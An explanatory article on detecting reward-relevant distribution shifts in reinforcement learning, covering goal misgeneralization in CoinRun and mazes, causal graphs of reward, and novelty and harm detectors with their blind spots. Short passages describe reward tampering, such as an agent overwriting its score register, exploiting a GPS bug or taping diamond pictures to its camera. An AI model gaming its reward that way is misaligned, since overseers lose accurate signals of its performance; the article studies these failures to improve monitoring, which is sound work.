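# Detecting shifts in the causes of reward versus shifts in its spurious correlates

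## Causes of reward and features that only accompany it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a numerical reward. The reward doesn't identify what produced it, so an agent may learn to follow a feature of its surroundings that always accompanied reward in training but did not cause it. As long as the feature and the cause occur together, the agent's score doesn't reveal the mistake. If they later occur separately, the agent can fail, and it may look competent while failing. Novelty detection, or out-of-distribution detection, is the building of monitors that raise an alarm when an agent meets conditions unlike those of its training. A monitor for this particular failure is hard to build because it should raise an alarm when the feature no longer accompanies the cause, but not when only the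 appearance of the surroundings changes.

### Reinforcement learning and CoinRun

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each state, or for each observation if the agent can't access the full state. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of training as finding the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$. $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

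CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built to find out how well agents cope with levels they have never played. A character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and touching any of the obstacles in between is fatal. Collecting the coin brings the only reward in the game. The level ends there, or with the character's death, or after 1,000 steps. A program called the level generator builds each level from a number, the seed, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The agent does not receive a list of positions. It receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. (A still image does not reveal speed, so Cobbe and colleagues painted two small squares into a corner to encode it.)

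CoinRun later became the first of sixteen games in Procgen, which Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Procgen's generators also choose the artwork and the location of objects. Langosco, Koch and colleagues modified this version of CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In their training levels, the coin, worth 10 points, was always at the right-hand end next to a wall. In their test levels, it was at a random reachable spot, and the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

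The change from training levels to test levels is a distribution shift, which is any difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. The term is broad enough to include a change in the colour of the sky.

### The causal graph of the game

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls a variable a parent, or direct cause, of any variable its arrow points to, and an ancestor of variables further along a chain of arrows. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule or conditional distribution by which it depends on its parents. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding its mechanism and leaving all other mechanisms unchanged. This is equivalent to erasing the arrows that point into the variable.

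Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. The textbook section *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* illustrates this with a lawn sprinkler that runs more often in the dry season. Finding the sprinkler on is evidence that the season is dry and rain is less likely, but switching it on by hand is not.

If only horizontal positions count, four equations are enough for the CoinRun training levels:

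- wall = level length
- coin = level length − 1
- contact = 1 if the character and the coin are in the same place, otherwise 0
- reward = 10 × contact

In the causal graph, arrows run from level length to the wall and the coin, from the coin and the character to contact, and from contact to reward. No arrow runs from the wall to reward, but the wall still predicts reward almost perfectly because the generator puts the coin beside it in every level, so a character that reaches the end also gets the coin.

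Suppose we intervene on the coin by replacing the second equation with "coin = 30" in a level 80 tiles long. Touching the coin still brings 10 points, but reaching the wall brings nothing. The wall was a spurious correlate, a feature that predicts reward in the training data but does not cause it, and the intervention breaks its correlation with the cause. The test levels of Langosco and colleagues intervene in the same way, replacing the rule that places the coin and keeping the rule that rewards touching it.

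A wall between the character and the coin would prevent the reward. In a fuller graph, the wall would therefore be an ancestor of reward, through the character's position, but not a parent. *11.1 Probabilistic Causal Models* defines a direct cause as a variable whose setting can affect another while everything else stays constant. If the character and the coin are both held in place, moving the wall doesn't affect the reward. "Cause" here means direct cause, because in the loose sense nearly everything in a level is a cause of reward.

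An agent can also follow a correlate without losing any reward. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes how an incidental attribute of a question can make an agent more likely to call a tool, such as web search, than the task warrants. For example, the agent may search the web when given a mathematics problem, ignore the results and still answer correctly. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training does not penalise the unnecessary search, so the habit can persist.

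### Parents depend on the variables in the graph

The causal parents of reward are its direct causes, and which causes are direct depends on the set of variables being considered. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a direct cause stops being direct when a variable that lies between it and its effect is added to the set.

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, have a notation that makes this easy to see. They divide the state into components and multiply each by an entry of a mask before it enters the reward function. In simplified symbols:

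$$\text{reward} = f(m \odot s,\; n \odot a,\; \text{noise})$$

Here $s$ is the state and $m$ its mask, $a$ is the action and $n$ its mask, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. A zero in a mask removes the corresponding component. In the motivating example, a robot arm has to put a ball into a goal, and the mask is meant to keep irrelevant parts of the state from distracting the learner. For a CoinRun state with the components character, coin, wall and background, the state mask is (1, 1, 0, 0). Adding contact as a fifth component changes the mask to (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), even though the game is the same.

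The causes of reward can also be described at a lower level. In the running program, a collision flag flips, a memory register takes the value 10, and the learning algorithm reads the register. In a causal graph that includes the register, the register is the only parent of the reward signal, and the coin is a remote ancestor.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function is typically a program on a nearby computer, and that a bug in some versions of Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. An agent that found such a bug could set its own score. The coin would still be in its usual place, but it would no longer affect the reward. A causal graph can represent this change only if it includes the register that stores the score.

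However, checking the register is the wrong way to detect the moved coin. The register holds zero at nearly every step of training and at every step when the agent runs past the coin, so nothing seems wrong until the level ends without a reward. (In deployment there may be no reward signal at all.) Coins, characters and contact are the better level of description because the designer's aim is about them and the generator's placement rule acts on them. Choosing this level requires a judgement about purpose that the graph does not provide.

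### Written rewards, learned rewards and intentions

When a reward is written as code, anyone can identify its causal parents by reading the source, which takes a minute for CoinRun. But a monitor outside the simulator receives only pixels, so someone still has to build a detector that extracts the coin's position from the image.

Many rewards have no such source code. To train a chatbot, developers commonly ask people to rate or compare answers, fit a second model (the reward model) to those judgements, and use its output as the reward. The parents must then be inferred, and it matters a good deal whether they are parents of the true reward or of the predicted reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides what an answer contains into causal factors, which carry the information needed to predict its reward, and non-causal factors such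 as length and style. In that account, the problem is that the non-causal factors also affect the predicted reward. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) similarly assumes in its theory that the true reward is a polynomial in the causal attributes alone, while the fitted reward can also have non-zero coefficients on the spurious ones.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025), which deals with scores for reasoning steps, places the causal arrow differently. Annotators tend to give higher scores to steps with certain stylistic features or a certain length, whether or not the logic is sound, so style and length are causes of the score itself. Length can therefore be both a spurious correlate of correctness and a genuine cause of the rating in the same data. A detector built around "the causes of reward" would treat a change in answer length as serious if reward means the rating, but as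 harmless if it means correctness.

Both the code and the ratings may fail to capture what the designer wanted. Everitt and colleagues separate the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. They imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The parent of the car's observed reward is the GPS reading, while the parent of the intended reward is the car's location. In another of their examples, an agent rewarded for the diamonds visible in a goal area in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera lens.

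CoinRun is the simple case because the coded reward and the intended goal are both about the coin, yet the agent still goes wrong. Langosco and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can happen even with a perfectly specified reward, and that it has the opposite signature from a badly specified one. The CoinRun agent scores poorly on the reward it trained on, whereas the car with the faulty GPS scores very well. Anyone still measuring reward would therefore detect the failure in CoinRun but not in the car.

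### What a novelty detector does

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) justifies checking at run time on the grounds that developers cannot list in advance everything an agent will meet. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) is a benchmark for such checks. In its set-up, a detector is first fitted to records of the agent operating normally. It then gives every step of a new run a novelty score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that something is abnormal. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

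A false alarm flags a change that does not matter, or flags one when nothing has changed, while a missed alarm is a failure to flag a change that matters. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed alarms but can add many false ones. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with faults such as corrupted observations and altered dynamics. At a threshold that caught 95% of the abnormal steps, the detector with the fewest false alarms still flagged 12.8% of the normal ones. At that rate, a clean run of 500 steps would produce about 64 false alarms, and an operator who investigates many of those will eventually start ignoring alarms.

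One of the simplest scores in *OOD-RL-Bench* is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$z = (x - \mu)^{\mathsf{T}} (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

where $x$ is the list of measured quantities, $\mu$ their average in training, $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix (how much each varies, and how they vary together) and $\lambda$ a small constant that keeps the inverse well behaved. It measures distance from the average and counts a deviation for more when it runs in a direction in which the training data hardly varied.

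Suppose that $x$ holds the positions of the wall and the coin, that each varies across training levels with a standard deviation of 10 tiles, that the coin is always one tile left of the wall, and that $\lambda = 1$. A longer level, with both objects 10 tiles further right than average, scores about 1. A level with the wall 10 tiles further right than average and the coin 10 tiles further left scores 200, because the combination is new even though neither position is unusual by itself. A detector that measured only the coin's position would give the second level a score of about 1 and miss the decoupling, even though the coin is the cause of reward.

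The same formula would behave quite differently on raw pixels. A new background changes most of the image's 12,288 numbers, while a displaced coin changes only a small patch, and only once the coin comes into view. Whether it does depends partly on the agent, whose actions, as Mittag and colleagues emphasise, help to generate its later observations. An agent that runs along the ground may never see a coin on a high ledge. Detectors that predict the next state from the current state and action miss the coin's displacement for a different reason. The character in the test levels runs and jumps exactly as before, so the predictions stay good while the agent runs past the coin.

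All of these detectors correctly measure novelty in the quantities they receive. The open question is whether they should receive the pixels, the features the agent has learned to follow, the causes of its reward, or those causes together with the features that used to accompany them.

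## Deciding which shifts should raise an alarm

The same distribution shift can severely reduce one agent's performance and leave another's unchanged, so a detector can't separate serious shifts from trivial ones by size alone. In a game much simpler than CoinRun, we can calculate exactly which agents the shift harms and which detectors would flag it.

### The coin and the flag

The game has ten positions in a row. In every training level, the generator picks one uniformly at random and puts both a coin and a flag there. The agent receives an image of the level, walks to one position and stops. It earns 10 points if it stops at the coin and nothing otherwise, even if it passes the coin on the way. The parents of reward are the coin's position and the agent's final position, and the flag is a spurious correlate. After deployment, a new generator draws the flag's position independently of the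 coin's.

Each object's own distribution stays the same. The coin still lies at each position in a tenth of the levels, and so does the flag. The difference is in how closely the two go together, which can be expressed as mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the other:

$$I = \sum_{c,f} p(c,f)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,f)}{p(c)\,p(f)}$$

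Here $c$ is the coin's position and $f$ is the flag's. In training, the ten pairs with $c = f$ have probability 1/10 each, while $p(c)\,p(f)$ is 1/100, so the mutual information is $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits. In the new levels, all 100 pairs have probability 1/100, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is 0. The flag and the coin are in different positions in 90 of those 100 pairs, so 90% of the new levels were impossible in training.

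An agent that heads for the coin and an agent that heads for the flag both succeed in every training level. In the new levels, the coin-follower still always succeeds, but the flag-follower succeeds only in the 10% of levels where the flag is at the coin. An agent that heads for the flag in a fraction $q$ of the new levels, and for the coin in the rest, has a success rate of $1 - 0.9q$ there. Someone willing to tolerate a loss of five percentage points would want an alarm for any agent with $q$ above about 0.056.

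### Four changes and two agents

The new generator decouples the flag from the coin. Three other possible changes in the same game affect the two agents differently.

| Change | In the game | Agent that heads for the coin | Agent that heads for the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent of reward takes new values | Coin and flag appear together at new positions 11 to 15 | Fails if it can't get that far | Fails if it can't get that far |
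| Only a correlate changes | The flag turns from red to blue but stays with the coin | No loss | Fails if it recognises only red flags |
| Parent and correlate decouple | Coin and flag take independent positions | No loss | Success falls from 100% to 10% |
| The reward mechanism changes | The coin now costs 10 points | Loses 10 points in every level | Loses 10 points in every level |

The harm from a change in the flag's colour or position depends on whether the agent relies on the flag. For an agent that follows the coin, an alarm about either change would be a false alarm.

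Whether to raise an alarm is less clear-cut when a parent of the reward takes new values. An agent can follow the right object and still lack the skill to reach it. An alarm is reasonable even if the agent turns out to cope, because its training gives no evidence about whether it will.

Unlike the other shifts, the change of reward mechanism harms both agents while leaving the images as they were in training, so no detector can find it from images alone. The rewards would reveal it immediately if they were still being recorded. A change of mechanism can also be harmless. If the 10 points came from the flag instead of the coin, and the two stayed together, neither agent would lose anything.

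An alarm rule therefore needs to account for both what changed and what the agent follows. Finding out what the agent follows takes experiments on the agent, because its training score is 100% whether it follows the cause of reward or a spurious correlate.

### Why the parents of reward are not enough

Measuring novelty only in the parents of reward prevents new backgrounds and recoloured flags from setting off the alarm, but a detector that receives only the coin's position also misses the decoupling here, just as it did in the CoinRun example. The coin's distribution hasn't changed, so no threshold or number of levels would help. Adding a separate detector for the flag's position wouldn't help either.

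The agent's final position is the other parent of reward, and for the flag-follower it is also uniform over the ten positions before and after the shift. A detector would find something new only by comparing the two parents with each other, which would show the agent standing where the coin isn't. This would distinguish the flag-follower from the coin-follower, which always ends at the coin, but only after the flag-follower had failed.

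To raise the alarm before the agent moves, a detector has to compare the positions of the coin and the flag. The two are never apart in the training distribution, so this detector catches a single new level 90% of the time, misses two in a row only 1% of the time, and never gives a false alarm on a training level. But it raises the same alarms for the agent that follows the coin. The detector should check only the correlates that the agent relies on.

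### Classifying shifts by the component that changed

Existing classifications of shifts mostly leave the agent's reliance out. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from everything that happens in one step: a state $s$, an observation $o$, an action $a$, the next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. They factor the joint distribution as

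$$p(s)\;p(o \mid s)\;p(a \mid s,o)\;p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

and define a shift as a change in at least one of five components. These are the distribution of initial states, the observation mechanism, the implementation of the policy (for example, the numerical precision of the hardware that runs it), the transition dynamics and the reward mechanism. They record separately when the change happens, which can be between training and deployment, during ongoing interaction, or both.

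This scheme puts a change of reward mechanism in its own category. It classes the other three changes in the table as shifts in the distribution of initial states, because the generator sets positions and colours when a level starts. A harmless blue flag therefore gets the same label as a displaced flag that reduces an agent's successes by 90%.

The published results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed show how much one component can cover. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they count both the weather and the road layout as part of the initial state. A training method called SVEA scored about 8% above its training level in the mildest weather change and lost about 96% on unfamiliar road layouts. (They read the training levels off published learning curves, so the percentages are approximate.)

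They also describe a shift that observations alone can't reveal. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera now mirrors the image, so the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time. Both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed, and the agent can notice only once it moves and the image moves the wrong way. They consider identifying the changed component from data an open problem.

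Deciding is difficult partly because different changes can produce identical data. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) represents each shift as an intervention on one or more mechanisms of a causal model, in which reward depends on only some of the state variables. In the paper's example, a fair coin toss starts to come up heads three times in four. This could happen because something turns half of the tails into heads, or because it turns all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

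The coin-and-flag game has a similar ambiguity, because a new rule for placing either the coin or the flag would make their positions independent. An agent that follows the flag fails in both cases, so we can raise an alarm without knowing which rule changed, but we need to know that to repair the generator.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

A classification from image recognition comes closer to the difference between new values and decoupling. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider a classifier that has to assign a label $y$ to an input. Some features of the input determine the label, by a rule that stays the same in training and testing. The remaining features $z$ don't determine it, and these fall into two sets. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the feature values that occur in only one of the two environments, and $\mathcal{T}$ contains those that occur in both. With $p$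 for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, the definitions are:

$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift, $D_{\text{div}}$, measures how much of the data in each environment has feature values that the other lacks. Correlation shift, $D_{\text{cor}}$, measures how much the relationship between shared feature values and the label differs between environments. The square root in its formula gives little weight to values that are rare in either environment. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. The standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour correlates with the label in the training data, and the correlation reverses in the test data.

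In the coin-and-flag game, let the label be the coin's position, which is the right place to stop, and let $z$ be the flag's position. All ten values of $z$ occur in both environments, so the diversity shift is 0. For a given flag position, the probability that the coin is there falls from 1 to 0.1, and the probability of each of the other nine positions rises from 0 to 0.1. These differences add up to 1.8. Each of the ten flag positions has weight 1/10, so the correlation shift is half of 1.8, or 0.9. By this calculation, the change is purely a correlation shift.

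Now let $z$ be the gap between the flag and the coin, which is a sensible variable for a detector to compute. In training the gap is always zero. In the new levels it is non-zero 90% of the time, and those values are all in $\mathcal{S}$, so the diversity shift is half of 0.9, or 0.45. When the gap is zero, the coin is equally likely to be at any of the ten positions in both environments, so the correlation shift is 0. The same levels now show a pure diversity shift. Whether a change counts as new values or as a broken correlation therefore depends on the variables chosen to describe it.

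To measure real datasets, Ye and colleagues make this choice by training a neural network to predict which environment a labelled example came from. They then estimate how densely each environment covers the features the network has learned. They argue that sufficiently wide networks will converge on the same features, which makes the measurement repeatable, but an agent may follow different features. The procedure also needs labelled examples from the new environment, and because it assumes a fixed labelling rule, it excludes changes in the reward mechanism.

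The distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift is still used for tabular data as well as images. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates correlation shift with an example in which the outcome depends only on a variable X, but a feature C equals the outcome in every training row and not in the test rows. The paper describes diversity shift as test data from a region of the input space that training did not cover. The correlation shift example also fits that description, because the combinations of X and C in the test rows are largely missing from training.

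The distinction is useful in practice because Ye and colleagues found that most of the training methods they compared beat ordinary training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. But it has a basic limitation for a monitor. Neither formula takes the agent into account, so the coin-follower and the flag-follower get identical scores.

### Testing for harm directly

Another approach is to check whether performance has dropped, regardless of the type of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue for raising an alarm only when a model's expected loss has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. Their test computes an upper confidence bound on the loss under the original conditions and a lower confidence bound on the loss since deployment. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus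 the tolerance. The bounds account for continuous checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same criterion of excess loss.

If the loss in the coin-and-flag game is 1 for a failed level and 0 for a successful one, this test gives the right result for both agents, because the coin-follower's loss stays at 0 and the flag-follower's rises to 0.9. But running the test requires knowing which levels failed. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume that at least some true labels eventually become available.

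The Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, developed for classifiers, does without labels for the new data. It assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect $N$ unlabelled new examples.
2. Train another classifier of the same type as the deployed one. Reward it for correct answers on the training data and for disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the new examples. Each disagreement gets a weight of only $1/(N+1)$, so disagreeing on all $N$ examples is worth less than one correct answer on the training data.
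3. Set aside the examples on which the two classifiers disagree, and repeat with the rest, using up to five new classifiers. The disagreement rate is the fraction of the $N$ examples set aside.
4. Do all this 100 times with held-out examples from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if the rate on the new examples is higher than in 95% of those runs.

If the training data determine the labels of the new examples, a classifier can't disagree with those labels without also getting training examples wrong. So when a classifier can easily disagree while still fitting the training data, the training data don't determine the new labels.

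The Detectron performs well with very little data. On tissue slides from unfamiliar hospitals, where the deployed classifier was less accurate, Ginsberg and colleagues detected the shift 97% of the time from ten examples, compared with 42% for the best competing method. On heart disease records from other health systems, a version that measures the spread of the classifiers' predictions detected the shift 45% of the time with ten examples and every time with fifty. All these tests allowed a 5% rate of false alarms.

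Suppose the deployed classifier in the coin-and-flag game picks the flag's position. The rule "stop at the coin" fits the training levels just as well, so a new classifier can learn it, make no mistakes on the training data and disagree with the deployed classifier in 90% of the new levels. The Detectron would correctly raise an alarm. But if the deployed classifier picks the coin's position, the new one can learn "stop at the flag" and again disagree in 90% of the levels, which triggers a false alarm. The Detectron detects that the training data fit both rules, which is useful to know, but it doesn't reveal whether the deployed classifier learned the wrong one.

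### Detectors that react to harmless shifts

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often detectors react to shifts that do little damage. They compared fifteen existing detectors on fourteen datasets, using models that classify the rows of a new table in a single pass with some labelled rows as a guide. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 percentage points, which made seven of the shifts harmful and seven benign.

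On census data about income, twelve of the fifteen detectors raised an alarm on practically every batch, even though accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift than before. One detector, the Mahalanobis distance, raised alarms that often on four of the seven benign shifts. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the usual match between bird and background breaks down, accuracy fell by 11.6 points, but the same detector raised an alarm on only 18% of batches.

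Nguyen and colleagues also proposed a detector, CALD, which adapts the Detectron's idea. It briefly retrains part of the model to change its predictions on a new batch while still predicting a set of labelled familiar rows correctly. These aims conflict on familiar data, so CALD raises an alarm when they conflict less than usual. The better of its two versions caught at least 99% of batches on six of the seven harmful shifts. But both versions also raised an alarm on more than 90% of batches on two of the benign shifts. The researchers chose a setting for these results using examples of the shifted data, which a real monitor couldn't do, although a fixed setting gave similar average detection.

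The false alarms have a mathematical explanation. Let $r$ be the ratio of a situation's new probability to its old one, and let $e$ be 1 where the model gives a wrong answer and 0 where it gives a right one. Provided that the new data contain nothing that was impossible before,

$$\text{loss of accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(r - 1)\,e\big]$$

Only situations where the model makes errors contribute to the loss, so a shift can move any amount of probability among the situations it handles correctly without reducing its accuracy.

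The original coin-and-flag game doesn't meet the proviso, but a small change fixes this. Suppose the flag is away from the coin in 1% of training levels, spread evenly over the 90 possible pairs. The flag-follower fails in exactly the levels where the two are apart. Such levels make up 90% of the new levels, so $r$ is 90, and the loss of accuracy is $(90 - 1) \times 0.01 = 0.89$. This matches the fall from 99% success to 10%. For the coin-follower, $e$ is 0 everywhere, so the loss is 0. A detector that measures only how the levels have changed receives the same data for both agents, so it can't be right about both.

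### What harm tests require of an acting agent

The most obvious requirement is a record of outcomes, which may be missing after deployment or arrive too late to be useful. Without one, a change in the reward mechanism cannot be detected, and Nguyen and colleagues list the equivalent change for classifiers as undetectable without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a possible substitute by Amoukou and colleagues, who train a separate model to estimate the deployed model's errors. This could work for an agent that sometimes failed in training, but the flag-follower never failed, so an error estimator would have no failures to learn from.

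The Detectron and CALD also assume that each input has one right answer. In CoinRun, many routes lead to the same coin, so two excellent policies may choose different actions at most steps. Disagreement about the next action would indicate very little. Disagreement about the destination would be more informative, but measuring it would require inferring the destination from the agent's behaviour.

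Both methods also need a batch of examples, ten to fifty in the Detectron's experiments and 128 in CALD's. Successive frames from one level are poor substitutes for independent examples, since each frame depends on the one before. If each level counts as one example and the agent keeps playing while the monitor collects its batch, the flag-follower will on average have failed nine times by the time a batch of ten is complete, and about 115 times for a batch of 128. That many failures may be acceptable in a game but would not be for a vehicle.

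The harm can also be estimated without waiting for failures. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose reproducing an observed shift on older data whose labels are known, and measuring how the model performs there. They stress that this requires knowing which mechanism changed, because a change in the population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift. With a simulator, the equivalent is to move the flag in otherwise familiar levels and run the agent before deploying it. The coin-follower would succeed in all of these levels and the flag-follower in a tenth of them.

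## Finding out which features a trained agent follows

To find out which of several coinciding features an agent follows, someone has to separate them and watch what the agent does. Call this a swap test. It has four steps:

1. List the features that coincided with reward in training. They can be objects, places, directions, colours or intermediate steps towards the goal.
2. Build levels in which two of these features come apart, and keep everything else as familiar as possible.
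3. Run the agent in many such levels and count how often it goes for each feature.
4. Compare the counts with a baseline, because an agent often runs into things that it isn't looking for.

An agent that earns a low reward in these levels may be pursuing a proxy goal, an unintended goal that earned reward in training because it coincided with the intended one, or it may simply be stuck. One way to check is to score the agent on the proxy goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which is mainly about a training method, reports this check for levels in which the two goals conflict. The agents were still competent enough to earn the proxy reward there, although the researchers never used that reward in training.

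Langosco and colleagues used a statistical check in a small grid world to test whether an agent was heading for some particular square or following a rule for acting that had no goal behind it. The first explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it is more useful as a definition than as a practical test.

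*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the agent must be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at least after a little further training. Without this condition, an agent that runs past a coin it cannot reach would count as pursuing the wrong goal.

### The coin, the wall and the right-hand end

An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level will sometimes hit a displaced coin by accident. To account for this, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent missed a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed a visible coin less often than that, so the coin had some influence on them.

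Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, the agent collected nearly all of its coins by accident.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it in the test levels, and more randomisation helped further. An agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its reward in this training, so even a slight difference in reward can favour the intended goal. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every training level, but only within the last fifth of the level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere in the level.

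These tests show that the agent isn't following the coin, but they don't show what it follows instead. It could be heading for the end wall or just moving right, since the wall is at the right-hand end of the level. To distinguish these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time, so its proxy goal was to move right.

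Langosco and colleagues trained the same agent with an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, but the two networks had learned different things. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In the levels with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character was just to the left of the wall, but the actor went straight past that point.

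Someone who had inspected only the critic would therefore have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, and a monitor built on that conclusion would track the wrong feature. If a level had a permeable wall in the middle and the coin at the far right, this policy would run through the wall and collect the coin, so an alarm about the wall would be false. The correlate to compare with the coin's position is a location, the right-hand end of the level.

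### Corners, keys and chests

The first maze experiment of Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent follows a place or an object. The agent, a mouse, had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner in training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner.

The researchers then retrained the agent with the cheese at random positions within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is less encouraging than the 2% result in CoinRun. One possible reason is that a mouse that goes to the corner of a small region is already close to the cheese, whereas running to the end in CoinRun clearly fails in the few levels where the coin is placed completely at random. How badly the proxy fails in the exceptional levels may matter, as well as how many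 of those levels there are.

In Keys and Chests, the agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest brings a reward. The largest number of chests it can open is

$$\min(\text{keys}, \text{chests})$$

The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every extra key let the agent open another chest. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen and spent the rest of the episode there.

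A key is an indirect cause of reward (an ancestor rather than a parent), not a spurious correlate, because the agent can't open a chest without one. The rules of the game stayed the same, but the numbers of keys and chests changed, and this changed the value of an extra key. A monitor that checked for decoupling only among non-causal features would miss this shift, so the list of candidates in the first step has to include intermediate causes that the agent might come to pursue for their own sake.

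### Colour, shape and the green channel

In the second maze experiment, the goal in training was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. The test levels instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the only route to the gem led through the line. Langosco and colleagues concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

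In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million episodes. They found that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines disappear about half of the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze with new objects in pure colours. They also found that an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time along the way, so they treated a score of 80% as a full preference.

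Most of their first 100 agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem. Neither a preference for yellow nor a preference for shape explains both results. The explanation is that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid will respond to both a green line and a yellow gem, but will have trouble seeing a red line.

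Which colour channel an agent used depended on the random seed of its training run, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. With a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one. This preference, which reflected the channel an agent used, accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly agents favoured a yellow gem over a red line.

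Two agents from the same training procedure can therefore earn the same training reward and follow different features. In a further batch of 512 agents, which learned to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A random sample of ten agents from that batch would have had about a 2% chance of including it. The result of a swap test applies only to the trained network tested, so anyone who retrains the agent has to repeat the test.

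### Predicting preferences from the training history

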